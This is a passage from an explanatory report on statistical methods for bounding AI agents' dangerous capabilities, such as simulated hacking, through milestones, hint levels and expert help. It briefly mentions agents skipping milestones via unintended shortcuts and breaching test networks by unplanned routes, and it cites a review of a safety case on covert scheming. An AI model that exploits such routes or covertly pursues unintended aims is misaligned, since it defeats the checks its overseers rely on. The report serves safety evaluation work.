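A human-written start helps when few attempts pass the earlier milestone, and it is the only choice when none do. It also gives every model the same situation, which makes models easier to compare. But it can bias the estimate. Clean code and clear notes may make the next step easier than it would be after the agent's own work, while an unfamiliar style, or not knowing things the agent would have learnt along the way, may make it harder.

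Using prepared starts can also break a link between the steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case in which a hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a run succeeds. Imagine that the booking agent finds the right way to use the airline's website in one run out of 20. It passes both milestones in those runs and fails in the rest. From prepared starts, it passes each milestone 5% of the time, so the product is 1 in 400, but its real success rate is 1 in 20. If the agent's own successful transcripts contain the insight, continuing from them would preserve it and give the right answer.

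To support an upper limit on risk, the pass rate from a prepared start must be at least as high as the agent's chance of passing from any situation it could reach by itself, whatever happened earlier in the run, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. Runs from prepared starts can't test it, so an evaluator who relies on human-written starts should at least try several different ones and report how much the pass rates vary.

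### Tasks that suit the method

Creating a Bitcoin wallet, one of the tasks in the original Google DeepMind evaluation, suits this method well. The agent has to download the software, create a wallet and generate an address, and it's hard to see how it could skip or reorder these steps. The result of each step is also easy to check and to recreate for the next run.

Puzzles with a fixed solution suit this method even better, because a prepared start is the same position an error-free run would reach, which is almost never true of a half-finished software project. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The researchers told the models which strategy to follow, so the researchers knew the exact position and correct move at every step. They could therefore estimate the success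 rate per step from a random sample of positions before paying for a run of a million steps. The error rate stayed stable as they added disks.

Evaluators can check whether their milestones are necessary by looking at successful runs, either from a stronger model or on an easier version of the task. If a fifth of those runs skip a milestone, the product of the milestone success rates will miss at least a fifth of the successes. This check takes little effort and catches the obvious mistakes, but it cannot rule out undiscovered routes that skip a milestone.

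The separate pass rates are often useful even when their product is not. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, includes a task in which the agent has to reach a certain state and use it later. Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled mostly with reaching the state, although at first it seemed to be bad at reusing it.

### Newer ways to estimate rare events

Most recent work on rare events in language models uses importance sampling. The evaluator alters the model so that the rare event happens often, then corrects for the alteration. Let q(x) be the probability that the altered model gives response x, and p(x) the probability that the original gives it. If h(x) is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

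(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

For instance, if 10% of the altered model's responses are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of those responses, the original's estimated rate of harmful responses is 0.01%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made harmful answers more likely by adding a fixed pattern to models' internal activity. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the model's weights to produce them. For particular tokens with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 billion, their method was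 on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model, 95% of repeated estimates were off by no more than a factor that averaged about 16.

Importance sampling doesn't require a list of milestones, but it can miss routes too. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does give, the estimate will usually be too low. Errors can also compound over long outputs, because the correction is a product of one ratio for every token. If each ratio is off by 1% in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, and an agent's run can be far longer. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, and these two versions need access to its internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Both teams tested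 it on text from fairly small models, not on agents doing long tasks.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to a small model's internal activity, which changes continuously and so allows adaptive levels. The paper estimates how often random inputs make the model choose a particular token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method was generally more accurate than the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

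For agents, the closest thing to an improved estimator is still splitting with many of the agent's own saved runs. Højmark and colleagues also suggest weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from molecular simulation that gives each run a weight and divides that weight among its copies. It could suit tasks that do not break neatly into milestones, because the evaluator only has to group similar situations and keep some runs going in each group, without deciding in advance which route leads to the goal.

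## What follows when every milestone attempt fails

Multiplying pass rates is most useful when the agent passes each milestone at least sometimes, but on dangerous tasks it often passes none. Developers look for tests that current models fail, because a test that a model already passes gives them no new warning.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a typical case. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking challenges in the company's existing set, which tested single steps of an attack, such as exploiting a known weakness. The company had expected models to outgrow this set and built 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and the company took this preliminary result to "confirm" that the model was below its capability threshold for cyberattacks.

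A record of failure on every milestone attempt is evidence that a model is safe, but not proof. Developers have often relied on such records. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that they mainly used "inability arguments", which hold that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to stop it. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), failed tests are not enough to support such an argument. Any model able to do the harm must also be able to pass the tests, the testers must have trained the model to do its best on them, and the model must stay incapable for as long as people use it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on how capable a model is, because nobody can tell whether the testers drew out its full ability. Under stated assumptions, an evaluator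 can still calculate how strong the evidence from failures is.

Google DeepMind makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. Even if all 200 attempts fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5% per attempt (the 95% upper bound by the rule of three), and a deployed agent may get thousands of attempts.

### What a failed attempt erases

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes a "clean sheet" and calculate what it implies about an agent that can keep trying. In their model, the agent must pass k milestones in order and gets B attempts, each at a single milestone. Its chance of finishing depends on the reset rule, which determines how much earlier progress a failed attempt erases.

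Suppose there are four milestones and the agent passes each with probability p. Under full reset, every failure sends it back to the beginning, so it has to pass four times in a row. Any particular four consecutive attempts do this with probability at most p⁴, and B attempts contain B − 3 such groups, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)p⁴. For k milestones and many attempts, this is about

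Bpᵏ

Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, and a failure costs it only the attempt. The k passes can then fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose k attempts out of B, so the chance of finishing is about

(Bp)ᵏ/k!

The first formula is accurate only when Bpᵏ is well below 1, and the second only when Bp is well below 1. Within those limits, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under full reset and multiplies it by 16 under full retention with four milestones.

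The difference soon becomes enormous. For an agent that passes each of four milestones 1% of the time, the chances of finishing are roughly:

| What a failure erases | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Everything since a save after the second milestone | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 99% |

### Forty failures

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a record that Phuong's team published in 2024. On a task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs from every prepared start. To find out how many attempts such a record covers, the evaluator

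1. finds the highest pass rate that forty failures leave open. At 97.5% confidence, (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p is 8.8%. The four rates could also differ, but equal rates give the largest product.
2. multiplies the four rates. 0.088⁴ is about 1 in 16,600.
3. chooses an acceptable risk and solves for the number of attempts. For a 1% risk under full reset, (B − 3)/16,600 must be at most 0.01, so B can be at most 169.

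The formula slightly overstates the risk, probably because it counts every group of four attempts, although the agent can start a new series only after a failure. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts. At 186, the risk could exceed 1%.

Under full retention, the same record covers only ten attempts. An agent with an 8.8% pass rate at each milestone has a 0.8% chance of finishing within ten attempts and a 1.2% chance within 11. Its chance within 100 attempts is 98%, so forty failures and no successes are compatible with an agent that would very likely complete the task if it could keep its progress and make more attempts.

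More tests help much less when the agent keeps its progress. These are the numbers of attempts covered at the same 1% risk, using the simple formula for full reset:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

The 1% also applies to one series of attempts, so if a thousand people each give the agent ten attempts and let it keep its progress between them, the results are consistent with up to ten completed tasks. This matters because model providers serve hundreds of millions of users a day, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) points out.

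Phuong's team had reported a success rate of less than 1 in 2,700 for one complete run of this task, starting at the beginning and ending at the first failure. This figure, which sounds far more reassuring than "ten attempts", is the team's usual 97.5% upper limit and assumes that every pass rate was equally likely before the tests. The team made no claim about repeated attempts. If the agent restarts from scratch each time, 27 runs at that rate carry at most a 1% risk of success, but this calculation doesn't apply to an agent that picks up where it left off.

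The 1 in 16,600 above does not correct the earlier figure either. It assumes nothing about which pass rates were likely beforehand, and its 97.5% has a different meaning. If an agent exceeds the risk limit, the procedure would approve it less than 2.5% of the time.

### When the assumptions fail

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. Højmark and colleagues found that agents did so even on tasks chosen for their fixed order, and Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 hacking challenges it solved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a larger example, a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, using attack paths that the designers had not placed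 there. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for these tests. Anyone writing milestones for such a network in advance would have to guess the route, and if the guess was wrong, an agent's failure to reach those milestones would be weak evidence of safety.

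The calculation also assumes that the agent's attempts are independent, which would be false if the booking agent's success at every step depended on one insight about the website. If 8.8% of runs began with that insight, there would be a 2.5% chance that it appeared in none of forty separate tests. But in use, the agent would finish the whole task in 8.8% of runs instead of one in 16,600, and each successful run would take only four attempts, whatever the reset rule.

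Learning from failure causes a similar problem. An agent that writes down why its last attempt failed may do better on the next one than it did in any test, so its pass rate could rise above the limit.

The remaining assumption, called the transport assumption, is that a prepared start is never harder for the agent than a situation it reaches by itself. Suppose the evaluator prepares a clean machine, but an agent working alone would by then have installed a useful tool and collected several passwords. The agent could then fail every test of a step that it would find easy if it had reached that step by itself.

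Limits on computing power can break this link too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. If a milestone takes three hours of work and every test stops after one hour, all forty runs will fail, and so will any further runs with the same limit. Nobody has then measured the agent's pass rate on the longer runs that a user might pay for.

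Developers don't always publish enough for outsiders to check this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers asked how strongly the model's test results supported that claim, not just whether it had passed. They could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument included long-term memory and tools, which teams would use it, or what oversight would apply. Without these details, an outsider can't compare the tests with real use or estimate how many attempts the model will get.

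### Dividing the tests among milestones

An evaluator with forty runs to allocate among four milestones should usually divide them equally. If all forty fail, the highest possible product of the pass rates is about 1 in 16,600 with an equal split, but about 1 in 5,800 with 25 runs at the first milestone and five at each of the others. Under full reset, the record covers 169 attempts with the equal split and 60 with the unequal one. The extra runs at the first milestone lower the limit on its pass rate, but having fewer runs at the other three raises their limits by more than enough to offset this.

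Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that an equal split is the best choice under full retention, however many attempts the agent gets. Under full reset, an equal split is close to the best choice when success is rare.

If the agent can save its progress at only some milestones, the evaluator should concentrate on the longest stretches between saves. Suppose the agent can save after the third of four milestones and gets 1,000 attempts. The evaluator doesn't know the pass rates in advance, but can calculate that the risk would reach the 1% target if every milestone had a pass rate of about 2.2%. At that rate, passing the first three milestones in a row takes roughly 95,000 attempts on average, while passing the last one alone takes roughly 46. An agent that gets through the first three will probably pass the last one in its remaining attempts, so testing the last milestone adds very little.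 The evaluator should split nearly all the test runs equally among the first three.

Steps that always succeed, such as a scripted installation, need no tests. If such a step comes first, it reduces the risk under full reset, because the agent has to use an attempt to repeat it after every failure. In one example with three certain and three uncertain steps, accounting for this reduces the number of failed tests needed to cover 100 attempts from 78 to 63.

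The evaluator must decide how many tests to run and how to divide them before seeing any results. Deciding this afterwards, or reporting only the tasks where everything failed, invalidates the stated confidence. If any test succeeds, this calculation no longer applies, and the evaluator needs one that allows for successes.

### Agents that save their work

Full reset suits tasks where failure has consequences the agent cannot control. For example, a failed break-in may set off an alarm, after which the defenders change every password and disconnect the machines the agent had taken over.

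A failed step rarely erases an agent's progress in programming, research or office work. Files stay on the disk, a stolen password usually still works, and the agent can read its own notes. A user can also save a copy of the whole machine after each milestone and return to it as often as necessary, as evaluators do when they make prepared starts. An evaluator should therefore assume full retention unless something specific would erase the agent's progress. If progress would survive only from certain milestones, an intermediate rule with saves at those milestones is more accurate.

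This makes it very hard to show that heavy use is safe. For a task with four milestones, showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed tests under full reset, but about 16 million under full retention. Nobody is likely to run 16 million tests of an agent on a long task. It is more practical to find out how far the agent was from passing, for instance by giving it increasing amounts of help until it succeeds.

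## Testing models with graded levels of help

To find out how much help an agent needs, evaluators run the same task at several assistance levels. For the flight booking, the levels might look like this:

| Assistance level | What the agent receives | What it no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the request | Nothing |
| Guiding questions | "When does the meeting start?", then "Which flights arrive before that?" | Split the task into steps and put them in order |
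| Rough plan | Search by airport code, pick the cheapest flight that arrives in time, pay with the company card | Find an approach as well as order the steps |
| Part of the solution | A working script that fills in the traveller's details | Carry out some of the steps |

Comparing the levels can show which ability is missing. If an agent fails with the guiding questions but succeeds with the plan, it can carry out the steps but can't find the approach. If it fails with the plan but succeeds with the script, it has a good approach but can't carry it out. This reasoning works only if each level removes a single difficulty, and few do. The plan above, for instance, also reveals that the search form needs an airport code.

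Some tests supply the idea and leave all the work. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, took their tasks from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3, and in each of 19 tasks the agent has to turn one record-holder's program into the next. It may get pseudocode, a description in words, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. Its score is the share of the speedup it recovers:

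(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that reaches 9 scores 50%. Agents built on leading models of early 2025 struggled to match the records even with detailed hints. The hints described the improvement, so finding the idea can't have been the only obstacle. The hints differ more in form than in amount, and it isn't obvious that an imitation paper helps more than pseudocode.

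### Cybench: guiding questions

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, used guiding questions on 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. In unguided mode it gets only the task. In subtask mode it answers a series of questions, such as which file contains the account credentials, and the last question always asks for the flag. Cybench has three metrics:

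- unguided performance is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the flag without the questions
- subtask-guided performance is the share in which it finds the flag after the earlier questions
- subtask performance is the average share of questions it answers correctly

In one task with five questions, GPT-4o got only the second wrong and found the flag. That run scores 1 for subtask-guided performance and 0.8 for subtask performance. Subtask performance is a form of partial credit, so only the other two metrics compare the same achievement at different levels of help.

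The 2024 scores are long out of date, but they illustrate problems that any test of this kind can have. Each model made one attempt per task:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |

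Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 tasks without guidance and six with it, a drop of 2.5 percentage points, while GPT-4o went from five to seven. Of the eight models tested, four solved more tasks with guidance, three solved fewer and one solved the same number. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

The two modes also had different step limits, 15 for an unguided agent and five per question for a guided one. A guided agent on a task with five questions therefore had 25 steps in total but only five to get the flag. An agent that needed ten steps to get the flag could succeed without help and fail with it, so a lower guided score doesn't prove that the questions hurt performance.

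Guidance did help with some harder tasks. The fastest human team's time is a rough measure of a task's difficulty. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken that team more than 11 minutes. When guided by questions, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had three attempts per task and a more flexible terminal. It scored 20.0% without guidance and 27.5% with it, and the hardest task it solved had taken people just over two hours.

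The model with the best subtask score, o1-preview, answered almost half of the questions but found only four flags in either mode. It often understood parts of a problem that it could not solve, although the five-step limit may have contributed to these failures. The hardest task had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The questions pointed to one of the techniques it required, but no model could carry out the attack. Zhang and colleagues note that this task takes several separate insights, so the models may still have had to find some of the ideas themselves, as well as carry them out.

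### OpenAI's tests with a plan and with code

OpenAI's safety report on the models o3 and o4-mini (2025) describes tests with stronger help. The company built two simulated networks, one like a small online shop's and a simpler one with two machines. The agent started with access to one machine and had to combine several weaknesses to reach sensitive data.

| Configuration | Help | Measure of success |
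|---|---|---|
| Normal | None beyond the goal and a login key | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| With hints | A rough plan | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| With solver code | Part of the code for a solution | Success rate per attempt |

Each model made 30 attempts per configuration on the shop network and 16 on the simpler one. No model solved either scenario alone or with hints, but o3 and o4-mini solved both when given the code.

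Comparing scores across levels of help can be misleading if the levels use different measures. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12, so it could score 72% with hints and 10% with code even if the code made no difference. Here the comparison is safe because the scores with hints were zero on the easier measure. But those zeros don't show that the model can't succeed with hints, because 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt (the 95% limit), which would give a 70% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

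OpenAI also recorded milestones, which were more informative than the pass/fail results. Without help, the models didn't get far into the shop network. With hints that named the relevant parts of the network and the rough order in which to approach them, o3 and o4-mini got much further, but they stopped when they had to run their own commands on the shop's web server. They got past this step when they were given the code. So once the models knew where to go and in what order, the remaining difficulty was carrying out a particular step.

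On the simpler network, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help and failed only at exploiting the final weakness. The company warned that its milestones were a rough measure, because it had left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect automatically. Some of the omitted steps may also have been difficult.

Older models failed on the shop network even with the code, partly because they did not always read it properly. Failure at the highest assistance level can therefore mean that the model never used the help, and evaluators can find this out only by reading the runs.

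OpenAI concluded that neither new model posed a high risk of autonomous attacks, since neither could solve a scenario without being given code. This was fair for the models as tested but less reassuring about their successors, because the runs with hints had stopped at an identifiable step that a somewhat better model might pass.

### Telling the agent where to look

A more recent test separates finding a weakness from exploiting it. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, set up 15 real web applications containing 110 weaknesses, and eight simulated company networks. Each level includes the information from the level before:

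| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| 1 | Which pages are vulnerable | Map of the network |
| 2 | Type of weakness on each page | Specific weaknesses and other concrete hints |

GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models tested, exploited 16.1% of the web weaknesses at level 0 and 33.0% at level 2. On the company networks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

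The kind of information that helped most differed between the two parts. On the web applications, most agents improved substantially, by up to 21.8 percentage points, when they were told which pages were vulnerable. Being told the type of weakness added less. Finding the vulnerable pages was evidently a large part of the difficulty. Without hints, GPT-5.5 exploited 35% of the weaknesses that were two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. On the company networks, information about specific weaknesses helped more than the map, which was of limited use to several agents because they still had to work out which machines to attack and how.

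Part of the gain may have come from saving steps. Each run had a limit of 150 steps on the web applications and 500 on the networks, and an agent that knows where to look can spend all its steps on the attack. Running level 0 again with a higher limit would show whether the agent could not find the weaknesses or just ran out of steps. Exploitation was also difficult, since GPT-5.5 still failed to exploit two thirds of the web weaknesses when it knew their location and type.

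### Revealing a growing share of the solution

Hand-written levels of help can be far apart. If a model fails with a rough plan but easily solves the task with working code, the evaluator knows only that the model needs an amount of help somewhere in between. When a complete solution exists, the evaluator can instead reveal it a little at a time.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, did this with school mathematics, competition problems and difficult academic questions. They removed the final answer from each reference solution and revealed a share H of the rest, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In one method, called truncation, the model saw the first part of the solution. In another, called masking, it saw the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden.

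Accuracy rose smoothly as H increased for every model, including those that scored near zero without help. With masking, accuracy climbed steadily, but with truncation it barely moved until most of the solution was revealed, probably because solutions often set up the problem before reaching the decisive step. A finding that a model needs 80% of the solution therefore means little unless the evaluator also says how they revealed it.

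Some models failed most problems even when given the whole solution except the answer. In the Delphi family, whose models were trained in the same way with different amounts of computing power, those trained with less than 10²² operations scored at most 12% on school mathematics with this much help.

van Adrichem and colleagues found that help and model size could partly substitute for each other. A simplified version of their formula is

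accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the computing power used in training (or of the model's size), the β values are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Increasing H by some amount has the same effect as increasing C by β₂/β₁ times that amount. If β₂/β₁ were 4, for example, revealing another quarter of the solution would be worth ten times as much computing power in training. The full formula also has a floor and a ceiling for accuracy.

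Researchers can forecast how larger models will score without hints by fitting the formula to small models with hints and then setting H to zero. Across the model families and tests, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for forecasts that used only unhinted scores. In the best-documented case, a forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%, of a model trained with a thousand times as many. That forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model influences the choice of every token.

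These results are promising for unsolved tasks, but they come from questions that a model answers in a single response. The models in each comparison also belonged to the same family, and only one of the five families was built specifically to study the effects of scale. It is not yet known whether the curves are also smooth for agents on long tasks.

For an agent, the equivalent of revealing part of a solution is to replay part of a successful run. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, tried this with base models, which have not yet had the training that makes them useful as agents and which almost never complete a software repair from the beginning. The team

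1. recorded successful repairs by strong agents,
2. ran the software's tests after every change to the code, to find the first change that made them pass,
3. replayed the run up to just before that change,
4. let the base model try to finish it, up to 16 times.

They ranked ten base models by how often at least one continuation worked. This ranking had a correlation of 0.988 (1 means identical order) with how the same models' fully trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified. Rankings from ordinary coding tests of the base models had correlations with the SWE-bench Verified ranking from 0.83 down to −0.39.

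That is an impressive result, though ten models are a small sample and the replayed runs came from SWE-bench Verified itself. The method is an extreme form of prepared start, because the model has only the decisive change left to make. It can show which of two models is likely to become the better agent, but a model's success rate on the last step does not measure its chance of completing the whole repair.

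### Models that ignore or misuse help

A model's score with hints depends on how well it can do the task and how well it uses advice, and models differ in how well they use advice. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) split reference solutions into three hints that did not reveal the answer. GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro without hints, but it gained less from each hint. Even the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash eventually outscored GPT-4o by more than 30 percentage points.

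The comparison without hints was not entirely fair to the Gemini models, because one of the two problem sets contained only problems that both of them usually failed. But the pattern also appeared on a separate set of olympiad problems, where a model judge compared each model's solutions with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o won 40.2% of the comparisons without hints and 26.6% with all three hints. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 51.4% and 48.0%. An evaluator who tested only with hints would have greatly underestimated how well GPT-4o performed without them, relative to the other models.

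A good plan does not always raise a model's score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, gave three recent models plans of varying quality for mathematics, programming, web search and office tools. Good plans raised the score in eight of the 12 combinations of model and task type, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one. GLM 5.2's score with office tools rose from 45.6% to 62.4%. The one decrease was in Gemini 3.7 Flash's programming score, which fell from 60.0% to 53.3%.

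Misleading plans lowered the score in all 12 combinations. In the worst case, Gemini 3.7 Flash's mathematics score dropped from 76.7% to 33.3%. In ten of the 12, plans that began well and then became misleading led to lower scores than plans that stopped at the same point. A single wrong step in an evaluator's plan can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. Someone other than the person who wrote the hints should check them, ideally by following them to a solution.

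Training can also change how a model responds to advice. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve problems despite misleading plans. Its unaided score on competition mathematics rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, but its score with good plans fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. Someone who saw only the scores with good plans would have concluded that the model had become worse at mathematics. Evaluators who compare successive models should therefore include unaided runs, even if they expect most of them to fail.

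### When a hint gives away the hard part

Some hints help much more than others of the same length. If an agent fails only at the seventh of ten steps, one sentence about that step might let it finish every time, while detailed instructions for the other nine would not help it finish at all. The number of hints an agent needs is therefore a poor measure of how far it is from success, unless the evaluator knows which difficulties the hints removed.

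Guiding questions can reveal part of the solution. In Cybench, asking which file contains a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login code reveals that such a flaw exists and that it is in one of the files, which an attacker without that question would first have to suspect.

The highest level of help can change the task itself. *Off-Context GRPO*, a training method from July 2026, reveals the reference solution in five stages of 20% each. The model completes the solution in the first four stages, but at 100% there is nothing left to complete, so it has to check the solution instead. Success at this level shows that a model can follow an argument, but is little evidence of whether it could have found one.

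Evaluators can check for this problem by giving the same help to a much weaker model. If it also succeeds, the success probably came mostly from the hint. On the simpler of the two networks in the o3 and o4-mini tests, the older models o1 and o3-mini also succeeded with the code, so o3's success there was not a sign of new ability. On the shop network, only the two new models could use the code, so success with the same kind of help was more informative.

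Searching hints for the answer is easy to automate, but people still have to read the matches. When van Adrichem and colleagues searched their rewritten solutions, they found matches in 19 of the 600 for competition problems and 158 of the 1,760 for academic questions. Most were coincidences, such as the same number occurring earlier in a calculation. Only four of the 19 and two of the 158 stated the answer.

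Giving away the hard part is sometimes reasonable. When the concern is misuse, it matters who could provide the same help outside the test. If an ordinary user could write the rough plan after an hour of reading, the model's success rate with that plan approximates the risk the evaluator wants to measure. If only an expert could write it, success with the plan mainly shows what experts could do with the model. It is also a warning that the model would become much more useful to non-experts if it learnt to write such plans itself.

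### Levels that can be compared across models

Two models given the same nominal level of help may not receive the same amount. In an extreme example, van Adrichem and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 family with the method in which a stronger model, the teacher, influences every token, using the same setting for each model. When the teacher and the tested model favored different tokens, the teacher's choice prevailed 51% of the time with the smallest model but only 37% of the time with a much larger one, whose predictions were more confident. At intermediate levels of help, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones.

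Written hints avoid this problem if every model gets the same text. The levels should also build on one another. The instructions for writing hints in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are a reasonable template. The lightest hint points to the key concept, the next describes the method or intermediate steps, and the most detailed gives substantial guidance but leaves the model to complete the solution. Evaluators should write all the hints before they test any model. If they write hints after watching one model fail, the hints will fit that model's mistakes and may not help another.

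Everything except the hint should stay the same, including the number of attempts, the measure of success and the total step limit. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the hint or from another difference. In a test like Cybench, a fixed step limit would mean giving the agent one total allowance of steps to divide among the questions as it likes.

Some of the gain may also come from adding any text, for instance because it draws attention to part of the problem. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests for this by pairing hints of increasing strength with matched controls. On six models, accuracy rose with the real hints and stayed flat with the controls, so the gain came from the content of the hints.

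Repeating tasks that have no hints shows how much scores vary by chance. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, 40 of the 255 puzzles in one set came with hints. Removing the hints lowered scores on those puzzles by 10.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, with most of the loss on puzzles that had two or more hints. Scores on the 215 unchanged puzzles moved by at most 1.4 points, although 9 to 13 of them changed in each direction between right and wrong. If answers to the hinted puzzles are equally unstable, chance would typically move a score on 40 puzzles by about 5 points. The drop for Opus 5.5 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the hints helped, and the drop for GPT-6.1 Sol is weaker evidence.

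The best level of help for telling models apart depends on the models and the task. Zhou and colleagues found that giving one or two of their three hints separated models best, because almost every attempt failed with none and most succeeded with all three. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that each solved less than 1% of competition problems unaided, and got the most accurate ranking by revealing 70% of the solution. On their academic questions, revealing all of the solution except the answer worked best. When they combined scores from several levels, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as well as five or six unhinted attempts.

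An evaluator who doesn't know the best level of help in advance should test several and publish the success rate at each. The lowest level at which a model succeeds in, say, half of its runs is a convenient summary, but the evaluator should also report the step at which runs below that level failed. The levels only have an order, so they don't show whether the move from questions to a plan is larger than the move from a plan to code. For this reason, some researchers instead assign a numerical penalty to each piece of information, as the guide in *Priced Guidance* (2026) does whenever it reveals part of the answer.

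## Counting how much expert help is needed

When an agent fails every attempt at a milestone, an expert can steer it past that point, and the evaluator can measure how much help it needed. Phuong's team at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with a method called expert best-of-N, which counts the expert's help in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The team also used the bits to estimate the agent's chance of completing the task alone, but in later tests such estimates were far too low.

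### How expert best-of-N works

At each step of the task,

1. the model proposes N possible next actions,
2. the evaluator removes duplicates and sorts the rest, with the ones the model considers most probable at the top,
3. the expert reads down the list and takes the first action that seems likely to make progress,
4. the agent carries out that action and sees the result.

Choosing number i on the list costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. Suppose an expert helps the booking agent find a flight and takes the first, third, first and second proposals:

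| Action | Number chosen | Cost in bits | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the search page | 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| Enter the three-letter airport code | 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| Sort the flights by arrival time | 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| Pick one within the budget | 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| Whole run | | 8.2 | 1/288 |

The costs add up and the probabilities multiply, so 8.2 bits and 1 in 288 are the same result in different units.

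In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits. The method assumes that the i-th proposal is the right choice with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list. They eventually shrink more slowly than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so choosing the tenth proposal counts as 6.8 bits of help instead of 10.

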